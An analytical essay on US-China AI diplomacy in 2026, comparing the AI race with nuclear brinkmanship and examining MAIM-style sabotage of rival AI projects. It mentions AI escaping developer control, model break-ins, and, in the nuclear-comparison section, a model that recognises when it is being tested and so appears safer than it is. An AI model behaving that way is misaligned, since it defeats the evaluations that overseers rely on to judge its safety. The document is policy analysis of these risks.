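Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated with Chinese officials about AI before the September summit. In June he said the biggest risk for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he put it more strongly, saying at an event that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

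Taken literally, this makes a Chinese victory as bad as any catastrophe, and in Katzke and Futerman's example that ranking favours racing. So Bessent can oppose a slowdown without believing that AI is safe, as long as he thinks racing lowers China's chance of winning by more than it raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race to China. Both seem to assume that China will keep developing AI regardless of what the United States does, the same assumption that makes the disaster cancel out in Tan's model. Cruz's preference makes sense if the weapons obey their owners, but who built them would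 matter little if people lost control of them.

President Trump went further in September and called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, which suggests that he thought loss of control very unlikely. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the American government thinks AI is risky, but that its main concern in dealing with China is technological competition. The export-control order of June 12 supports her view, because officials were willing to disrupt two leading American models when they saw an immediate danger.

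Export controls are a clumsy way to stop a dangerous model. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access as a side effect. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block the training or release of a model directly, but Congress would have to pass it. When a group of Democrats asked Johnson in September to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards, he objected that haste would help China.

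Trump had softened by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A growing number of technology outages at home had also put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

Trump still put a limit on what safety could cost. Frudd (2026) quotes him in *Bessent* as open to "reasonable" regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In expected-value terms, a fixed limit like this makes sense only if he thinks regulation would do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

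Trump also said that the United States was leading "by a lot". In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead is a reason to slow down. Bessent drew the opposite conclusion in an interview on November 20. He said that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defence was to keep American companies at the frontier. On this view, a lead brings benefits every day, as it does for the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so slowing down gives up some of that benefit even if the leader is sure to win.

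### How Beijing ranks the risks

Chinese leaders talk about loss of control more readily than Trump does. Xi warned of it over the summer. In Washington on September 24, he said that both countries had the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

China's government rejected Amodei's call to slow down. The Foreign Ministry said that "narratives of threat" served only to disrupt global AI governance. According to Wang, Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Amodei had given Chinese officials grounds for this suspicion by proposing that democracies keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies to make room for slower development. A country that is behind would gain little from this proposal unless it thought the danger was close.

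American executives think recursive self-improvement could soon escape human control, as Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI*, an essay for the New York Times. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they expect that moment to be a long way off. Chinese policymakers mostly seem to agree with the companies, and concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy.

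Chinese officials worry most about political and social risks. They don't want deepfakes of their leaders or chatbots that depart from the official line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. They also worry about psychological dependence on chatbots, harm to children, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Most new AI models for the public must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests before release. China can therefore already block a model, a power that Amodei wants Congress to create in the United States, but it uses that power mainly against political and social risks.

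Chan sees limited signs of change. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led cyberattacks could threaten critical infrastructure. A US security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could break into accounts on WeChat, China's largest messaging service. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, and a senior official at the country's internet regulator cited American incidents when warning of "extreme loss of control".

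These examples all involve American technology. An official who fears that an American model will escape its developer's control has reason to want warnings from Washington, but not necessarily to slow down Chinese companies.

Some Chinese researchers see the danger as much more urgent. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the catastrophic risks and the "hidden danger of human extinction" are growing by the day. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, supports cooperation but told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or a grand agreement "might not be the right frame" for Chinese companies and officials. Ng would start with shared advice on cybersecurity, joint work against misuse by terrorists, and low-level talks on technical details. These steps would need far less trust than a slowdown, but they wouldn't limit the speed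 of development.

The two countries also disagree about why they are talking, and may misjudge each other's motives. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten controls on Chinese AI, Asia Times (2026) reported. If officials on each side believe the other agreed to talk out of weakness, both may hold out for better terms.

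### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. About nine people from each side met for seven hours, according to Bloomberg News' *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). They reached no concrete agreement and set no date for another meeting. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about export controls.

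On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and made a narrower promise, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out handing the final decision to a machine, but it doesn't stop either country from using AI to detect an attack or advise a president.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House didn't confirm the agreement. Officials held the first session in September, as part of trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

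The Washington summit, from September 23 to 25, produced firmer terms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not just superintelligence in the usual sense. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November. The two countries also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

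China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Judging by the summary in KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026), the list matches the American text on the dialogue, the November date and the incident channel. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

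The governments' accounts differed on a smaller point. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Even this trivial difference is a reason for caution when only one government describes what the leaders agreed.

Nobody has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each country would have to tell the other. Older agreements were more specific. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send questions about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which were already staffed around the clock, according to a text published by The American Presidency Project. In 2015 the United States and China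 promised to review each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, set up a hotline for disputes about those requests, and meet twice a year, according to the terms reproduced in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015).

On November 10, Bessent said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

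Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. China objected, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

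Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview, he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The first version could cover every target an AI system picks, while the second could allow a commander to approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines.

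### The United Nations

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security on September 23, the day Xi's visit to the United States began. Industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed ambassadors on the risks. The briefing didn't create obligations for any country. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto any that would limit them.

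No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China and more than 110 other countries co-sponsored. China then worked on its own proposal about the gap between rich and developing countries. Bloomberg News describes both as part of a contest to lead the global discussion.

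China has said since the Geneva talks that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). China may expect more support at the UN than in talks with Washington alone. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones.

Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, most recently in November. A ban would go much further than the Shenzhen understanding, but Guterres can't make states accept one. The UN could still give middle powers a say they don't have in US-China talks, and it could host inspectors if Washington and Beijing agreed to let them in.

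### What each side could check

The table compares what the two countries have accepted with what either could find out about the other.

| Date | Step | Commitment | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2024 | Lima statement | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Very little, because command systems are secret |
| September 26, 2026 | SI Dialogue | Exchange views, with the next exchange by November | A missed meeting |
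| September 26, 2026 | Incident channel | Set up a line of communication | An unanswered call, or an incident that comes to light without a warning |
| November 10, 2026 | Bessent's speech | None, though he expects an exchange of testing methods | Nothing, because there is no promise to break |
| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | A human takes part in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Very little, because military records are secret |
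| November 20, 2026 | Trump's "joint guardrails" | No published terms | Nothing yet |

The incident channel is easier to check than the military promise, but only for some incidents. If an American model broke into a Chinese company, China might discover the attack and would then know whether Washington had warned it. China would probably never hear about a model that misbehaved inside an American laboratory. Google's slow disclosure of its models' break-ins suggests that Washington might not hear about it either, in which case it couldn't warn China.

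The Shenzhen understanding would be hard to check even if both countries gave each other some access. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither country has defined a "major" action or said how much human involvement is enough. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but may not have time to assess them. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would protect human judgment in the American armed forces, but Congress hasn't passed them. In September the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

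An agreement to slow AI development would need much more. Inspectors would have to find the chips, learn who was using them, and tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

Large data centres are hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman argue, so the first task looks feasible. American export records also help show how many advanced American chips China has bought. That count will become less useful as China makes more of its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build a domestic supply. He thought they were still many years behind. A policy meant to keep China behind may make a later agreement harder to police, because it gives China another reason to build chips that Washington can't track.

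Learning who is using the chips is harder. A data centre's location doesn't reveal whose model it is training, because customers can rent chips from abroad. The Commerce Department wrote its November rules because Chinese organizations could rent advanced chips this way. The data centre's owner would have to identify its customers, and inspectors would need a way to check what the owner told them.

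Only someone with access to a company's records could do the third task reliably, because developers can use the same chips for training and for running finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted outside evaluators, so outsiders can work inside a frontier company. But admitting people who answer to a rival government would be a far bigger step, and none of the published terms provides for it. A neutral team could report only whether a company had kept to the agreed speed, but each government would then have to trust the team not to leak secrets and the other country not to run a second project elsewhere.

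Inspectors would also have to work quickly. In Gan's main example, a laggard that secretly resumed development two years into a pause could catch up in 5.7 months. A dialogue that meets every few months to exchange views would be too slow to detect this in time, even if officials were honest with each other.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests an approach that needs no verification, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because it thought this was in its interest, whatever the other did. This could work well for improving security or testing, but it works less well for slowing AI development, because a country that fears losing the race has a reason to slow down less than it would under an agreement.

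### First steps or a way to manage the race

Optimists can point to progress since 2024, when the Geneva talks ended without a date for another meeting. In September 2026 both governments published matching promises to keep talking and to set up a channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, as saying that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". After the May summit, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

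Talks can matter even if they begin with small subjects. In a coordination game, mistrust prevents mutual restraint, and officials who have handled a few incidents honestly may trust each other more and learn how the other government sees the danger. Chan thinks the two countries should start with such subjects before they debate a global slowdown or an arms control treaty.

The agreements so far give more support to the sceptical view. None of the published terms limits the size of a training run, the capabilities of a model or the speed of development. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

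In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion about the trade and investment boards that came out of the May summit. It called them a "management device" that left the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips, out of the talks. AI has since become part of the talks, but Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

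The United States and China may not agree on what they are trying to stabilize. In September they promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But many American officials think an advantage in AI keeps their country safe.

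Managing incidents would be worthwhile even if the race continued. A warning through the channel that a cyberattack came from a runaway model rather than the other country's army could prevent a war. The channel does much less to prevent loss of control, because by the time anyone uses it, a system has already done something its developer didn't intend.

Making the race safer may also make countries more willing to accelerate. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint can hold when each country's loss from the added danger of accelerating is greater than 3. Part of that loss comes from the risk of war. If crisis management lowered the total from 4 to 2, the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would accelerate. One communication channel is unlikely to have such a large effect, and avoiding a war is good in itself, but handling incidents well won't necessarily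 slow the race.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. An agreement to limit AI training or allow inspections of data centres would be good evidence that they were moving towards restraint, because either would require them to give something up. An agreement to hold more talks would not be evidence either way.

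## Comparison with nuclear escalation

In 2026, senior American officials rejected slowing down AI as a precaution against a possible catastrophe. Four years earlier, a different administration had limited its military aid to Ukraine, partly because Russia might use a nuclear weapon. A nuclear threat and a dangerous technology create risk in different ways, so supporting only one of these decisions is not necessarily inconsistent.

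### Threats that leave something to chance

A country can't easily use nuclear weapons to win a dispute with another nuclear power. If both could still strike back after an attack, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal, so nobody would believe a threat to start one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A country can credibly threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war, such as sending its warships to confront an enemy's, even though it would never choose the war.

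Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's illustration, in which two climbers argue while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can keep stepping closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives in.

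The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns the idea into a formula. A country gains w if it wins the dispute, loses s if it backs down, and loses d if the crisis ends in a nuclear attack. If it could win by running a risk r, it should stand firm as long as:

w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s

This is the same as:

r ≤ (w + s) ÷ (w + d)

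Powell defines a country's resolve as the highest risk of nuclear attack it would accept rather than back down. Suppose a country values winning at 10, backing down at −10 and a nuclear attack at −190. It should accept a risk of up to 10%. If the attack were ten times as bad, the limit would fall to about 1%.

In practice the country should back down sooner, because standing firm doesn't guarantee that its rival will yield. In one of Powell's examples, each country thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A country whose own resolve is 10% then backs down when the risk reaches about 1.5%.

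If both countries know which of them has less resolve, that country backs down at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each country thinks it may have more resolve than the other. A country also does better if its rivals think it has strong resolve, so its leaders have a reason to hide their fear.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, wanted to attack the missile sites and assured Kennedy that the Soviets would not respond. According to Time, he said the blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" and would lead to war. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove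 its own missiles from Turkey.

The best-known estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis is "between one in three and even". Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes it to later historians, though writers usually attribute it to Kennedy himself. The same historians put the likely deaths at 100 million, which gives an expected loss of 33–50 million lives. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modelled the crisis as brinkmanship and also concluded that it came very close to the brink.

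It is hard to believe that Kennedy knowingly accepted a one in three risk of nuclear war just to win the dispute. If backing down was as bad for him as winning was good, Powell's formula justifies that risk only if nuclear war was no more than five times as bad as backing down. Kennedy may have thought the risk was lower when he chose the blockade. He may also have thought that every option was dangerous, since an air strike could have started a war and backing down could have encouraged Soviet pressure on Berlin. The decision depended on how much risk the blockade added compared with those options, which the famous odds don't measure.

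The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, found that leading American officials believed war could come without either side deciding to start it. They accepted some risk of this and used it to influence the Soviet Union, as Schelling's theory predicts.

### Ukraine in October 2022

In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set up a team to prepare for unlikely events with very large consequences. One possibility was that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *Excerpts From 'War'* that the American intelligence estimate of this risk rose from about 5% to 10% and then to 50%.

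The 50% estimate applied only if the war went very badly for Russia, and accounts differ on how badly. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which summarizes Woodward's book, gives the condition as Ukrainian forces surrounding 30,000 Russian troops in the city of Kherson. In The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks ‘a lot’ about what ‘we could’ve done differently’* (2025), Sullivan describes the condition as a "catastrophic collapse of Russian lines". The New York Times' *Biden’s Armageddon Moment* describes a Ukrainian breakthrough that threatened Crimea.

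The overall risk was therefore lower than 50%. If a Russian collapse had a one in five chance, and the risk without a collapse was still 5%, the overall risk would have been 14%. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later used a similar figure, saying that even if the probability had risen only from 5% to 15%, "nothing is more serious" when it comes to nuclear weapons (Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says*).

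These numbers came from expert judgment. The United States had intelligence about conversations inside the Kremlin, and the New York Times reports that a senior Russian commander was discussing the logistics of detonating a nuclear weapon. There was no evidence that Russia was moving any nuclear weapons. In *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan told the podcast host Jordan Schneider that the analysts had studied the question closely and drawn on views from across the intelligence agencies. Nobody can check their estimate, because the collapse that officials had feared did not happen when Russia withdrew from Kherson that November.

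Biden told Sullivan to warn the Russians, and sent President Vladimir Putin a message about the "catastrophic consequences" of using nuclear weapons. On October 21, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart that the United States could not overlook the use of a nuclear weapon of any size. He said Washington had withheld some weapons from Ukraine and restricted the use of others, and threatened to reconsider those limits. Biden also asked Xi Jinping for help, and Blinken said the United States had reason to believe that China told Russia, "Don't go there."

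American officials also worked through, step by step, what might follow a Russian nuclear strike. According to Woodward, Biden told advisers that he would not respond with nuclear weapons to a battlefield strike in Ukraine. His other options ranged from a warning shot that killed nobody to a conventional attack inside Russia, and he feared that any direct clash could lead to a world war.

### Whether caution invites blackmail

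American aid continued throughout, but within limits. According to *Jake Sullivan's Trial by Combat* (Glasser, 2023), Biden's instructions were to send no American troops, supply no weapons for attacking Russian territory, and avoid giving Putin grounds for nuclear escalation.

In *Jake Sullivan on National Security*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2025) put the case for such limits to Sullivan, which is that even a 0.01% chance of nuclear escalation seems to weigh very heavily because the outcome would be so bad. *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* quotes a speech in which Biden doubted that anyone could use a tactical nuclear weapon and "not end up with Armageddon".

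A more powerful weapon might help Ukraine win but also make escalation more likely. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds this kind of trade-off to the standard model. The case for withholding a weapon is strongest when the weapon would achieve little. Sullivan argues that supplying F-16 fighters, Abrams tanks and long-range ATACMS missiles earlier would not have changed the war much. By February 2025 Ukraine had only about 18 F-16s and 16 pilots, and in his view the hundreds of ATACMS it fired in 2024 had no dramatic effect.

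Mounk also gave the opposing argument. A nuclear power can always create a tiny risk of escalation, so a government that gives such risks absolute weight lets its adversary dictate its policy. This resembles Pascal's mugging, except that Russia does have the weapons. Some critics called Biden's limits "self-deterrence". In September 2024 the Czech foreign minister, Jan Lipavský, said that Putin was trying to intimidate Ukraine's allies and that they should not yield (Ukrainska Pravda's *US chief diplomat comments on Putin's latest nuclear threats* (2024)).

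An expected-value calculation can account for blackmail if it includes later threats. Suppose a nuclear war would score −1,000, a concession would score −5, and standing firm carries a 1% risk of war. Standing firm then scores −10, so conceding looks better. But if conceding would lead to more than one further demand of the same kind, standing firm the first time is better, provided that it ends the demands. If the risk of war were only 0.1%, standing firm would be better even if no further demands followed.

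Sullivan says it would have been irresponsible to give the intelligence estimate no weight, but also that no algorithm could have determined what the government should do. He compares the problem to walking along a mountain path with a cliff on one side, where the walkers have to keep moving but don't have to walk along the edge.

Washington gradually sent more powerful arms and Russia didn't use nuclear weapons, which gives the critics some support. But officials had put the risk at 50% if Russian lines collapsed, and they didn't collapse, so this is weak evidence about that case. The American and Chinese warnings may also have helped deter Russia.

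A government could instead try to make itself harder to blackmail. In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, argued that the United States needed missile defences because hostile states could otherwise hold its people hostage. Powell's 2003 article finds that such defences would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States unless they were extremely effective, because even a government that understood the defences' limits would feel able to push harder in a crisis. Better but imperfect AI safeguards could similarly raise the risk of a catastrophe if they made companies willing to move faster.

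### Whether holding back brings safety

A country that backs down in a nuclear crisis usually escapes the danger from that crisis. A country that slows down its AI development could still suffer a disaster that a rival causes. Let q be the chance of disaster if the country holds back. Powell's condition for going on then becomes:

r ≤ q + (1 − q)(w + s) ÷ (w + d)

In the first example, the country would accept a risk of up to 10%. If it would still face a 30% risk after holding back, it would accept up to 37%. This limit still falls as the disaster gets worse, but towards 30% instead of zero.

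Tan uses this difference to argue that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AI. Let V be the value of a successful nuclear first strike, I its cost, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, and D the loss if it fails. If a country that waits is safe and scores 0, a first strike is worthwhile only when:

V > [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

In Tan's AI race, where π is the chance that the system works as intended, the bar for deploying before a rival does is lower if the winner takes everything:

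V > I ÷ π

The table uses a cost of 1 in both cases.

| Chance of success (π) | Loss from disaster (D) | Value needed for a nuclear first strike | Value needed to deploy AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 22.9 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 500 | 215.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 50 | 460 | 10 |
| 10% | 500 | 4,510 | 10 |

The threshold for a nuclear first strike rises with the damage a war would do, while the threshold for deploying AI doesn't depend on how severe a disaster would be. But the first formula is also Tan's break-even condition for AI when the winner takes everything. The two columns differ because Tan compares a nuclear strike with continued peace, but compares deploying AI with letting a rival deploy it.

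The nuclear result holds only if the rival won't attack a country that waits. The AI result holds only if the rival is certain to deploy, the system is equally likely to fail whoever builds it, and a disaster would hurt both countries equally. Tan also assumes that a successful AI would leave the losing country unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts this would be true of a country with nuclear weapons.

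Waiting isn't always safe in a nuclear standoff. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two countries' fears of attack might feed each other, because each country also fears what the other's fear might lead it to do. If q is the chance that the enemy attacks a country that waits, and such an attack also costs D, the bar for a first strike becomes:

V > [I + (1 − π − q)D] ÷ π

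With a 70% chance of success, D cancels out of the formula when q is 30%. If q is higher, a costlier war makes a first strike more attractive. Two nuclear powers whose weapons couldn't survive an attack could therefore be in much the same position as the AI rivals Tan describes.

Weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, make a successful first strike much less likely. If the chance of success is only 1%, D disappears only when a country is 99% sure that its enemy will attack. AI has no obvious equivalent, though some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could restrain a country close to building superintelligence.

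### Decisions, warnings and experience

A nuclear war normally needs somebody to order a launch, even if in panic or because of a false alarm. The political scientist Rose McDermott traces part of the chance in brinkmanship to differences in leaders' self-control and tolerance for risk. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, Trachtenberg goes further and questions the idea of a great war that nobody decides to start. He thinks strategists drew this idea largely from the crisis of July 1914, before the First World War. If he is right, brinkmanship carries less risk than Schelling thought, and the officials of 1962 were wrong about how a war might begin.

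A loss of control over AI can happen without anyone ordering it, if a developer trains or releases a system that it wrongly believes is safe. Austin could try to deter Putin by threatening consequences, but a threat of retaliation does much less to prevent a disaster that nobody intends. Deterrence is more useful against people who might misuse AI or start a war over it.

Warning signs are also easier to interpret in a nuclear crisis, though still imperfect. In 2022 American officials weren't certain they would notice Russia moving tactical weapons, which are small enough to move quietly, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. But they knew what to look for and could see that the danger depended on events at the front. The break-ins of summer 2026 were warnings to AI developers, but nobody knows what the last warning before a loss of control would look like. A model that recognizes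 when it is being tested may also appear safer than it is. Powell's country can plan to back down when the risk reaches 1.5%, but an AI developer can't reliably tell when it has reached such a limit.

Developing AI also brings benefits along the way, which escalating a nuclear crisis doesn't. Kennedy would have been glad to get the missiles out of Cuba without any confrontation. AI companies earn money and make scientific progress as they go, so they would have reasons to continue even without a rival. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10 in the earlier example of Powell's formula, the acceptable risk would rise from 10% to 38%. But slowing down only delays many of AI's benefits, whereas a country that backs down in a crisis usually loses what was in dispute.

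Governments have decades of experience with nuclear weapons and know what one can do to a city. Powell cites a calculation that a 20-kiloton bomb would kill 40,000 people in a sparsely populated city without civil defences. That experience is much less useful for estimating the probability of war. Even if the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was one in three, peace was still the more likely outcome, so the crisis's peaceful end barely tests the estimate. Powell also warns that the relative stability after 1963 may be a poor guide to a crisis with a new nuclear state.

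No one knows from experience how likely an AI disaster is or how large it would be. Sullivan told Schneider that American AI strategy contains hidden assumptions, including about how quickly AI will reach superintelligence. He wants officials to identify steps that make sense whether progress is fast or slow, and others they can adjust as they learn more. His team had prepared its nuclear playbook before the alarm of autumn 2022.

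### Whether consistency means yielding to both

Someone who would slow down AI because of a 5% risk of catastrophe doesn't have to give in to every nuclear threat that carries the same risk. A concession is worth making only if it lowers the risk by enough to justify what is given up. Somebody who makes a nuclear threat to get something may make another if the first one works, whereas taking a warning about an AI system seriously doesn't make the system more dangerous. If a concession lowers the risk of nuclear war by one percentage point now but leads to two later threats that each add one point, the total risk goes up.

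But people can exploit fear of AI too. A country that is behind could threaten to race recklessly unless the leader shares its technology, or a government could exaggerate the danger to make its rivals slow down, as Beijing suspects Washington of doing. Anyone worried about AI should consider whether giving in would encourage more threats. A mutual slowdown with inspections is harder to exploit, because each side has to give something up and can check that the other has too.

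The reverse claim is that anyone who would yield to a nuclear threat must also support slowing down AI, and it fails for a similar reason. Withholding a missile from Ukraine removes one possible cause of escalation, but a pause by one AI company may hardly change the risk if its rivals carry on. A person could therefore support Biden's limits and oppose a pause by a single company, or refuse to yield to nuclear threats and support an international slowdown.

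A politician who would withhold missiles over a 5% chance of a single nuclear strike cannot consistently ignore a 5% chance of human extinction from AI just because the probability is small. They would need another reason, such as a belief that slowing AI development would not make extinction less likely.

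## Sabotage and preventive strikes against a rival's AI project

A country that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it may consider damaging the rival's project. Preventive action means using force or sabotage now against a threat expected later. In Tan's example, the follower expects a payoff of −15 if the leader deploys its system and 0 if nobody deploys. If the follower were sure it could stop the leader, it would gain by attacking as long as it lost less than 15 from the attack and its consequences. If the attack had an even chance of working, the limit would be 7.5.

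Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection of essays by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes pre-emption, in which a government strikes just before an enemy does, from prevention, in which it attacks because it would rather fight now than later. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. An attack on a data centre whose AI might become dangerous in two years would normally be preventive.

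### The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would not sit and watch a rival build superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument has four steps:

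1. The stakes are existential. If the rival keeps control of superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. Other countries can see the project coming, because it needs enormous data centres and spies can get into most AI companies.
3. They can also disable it, starting with covert disruption and going as far as military attack.
4. A country that knows this will therefore not try to race to superintelligence alone.

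In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, which promises retaliation after an attack, because countries threaten to act before a rival finishes its AI project. They expect governments to consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They want to make the danger more predictable through a known sequence of escalating responses, talks about what would provoke an attack, and eventually inspections.

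### Whether a rival's lead would be intolerable

The theory assumes that the leader would end up far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, partly because China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote in April 2025. They also point to model theft and nuclear weapons, as other sceptics of the winner's advantage do.

Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the theory with two colleagues in 2025 and, after Hendrycks and Khoja replied, took his criticism further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built, so there would be no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest.

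Hendrycks and Khoja give the usual reply that a short lead could grow quickly once AI did AI research without human help, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". They add that people would supervise AI least at this stage, so even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

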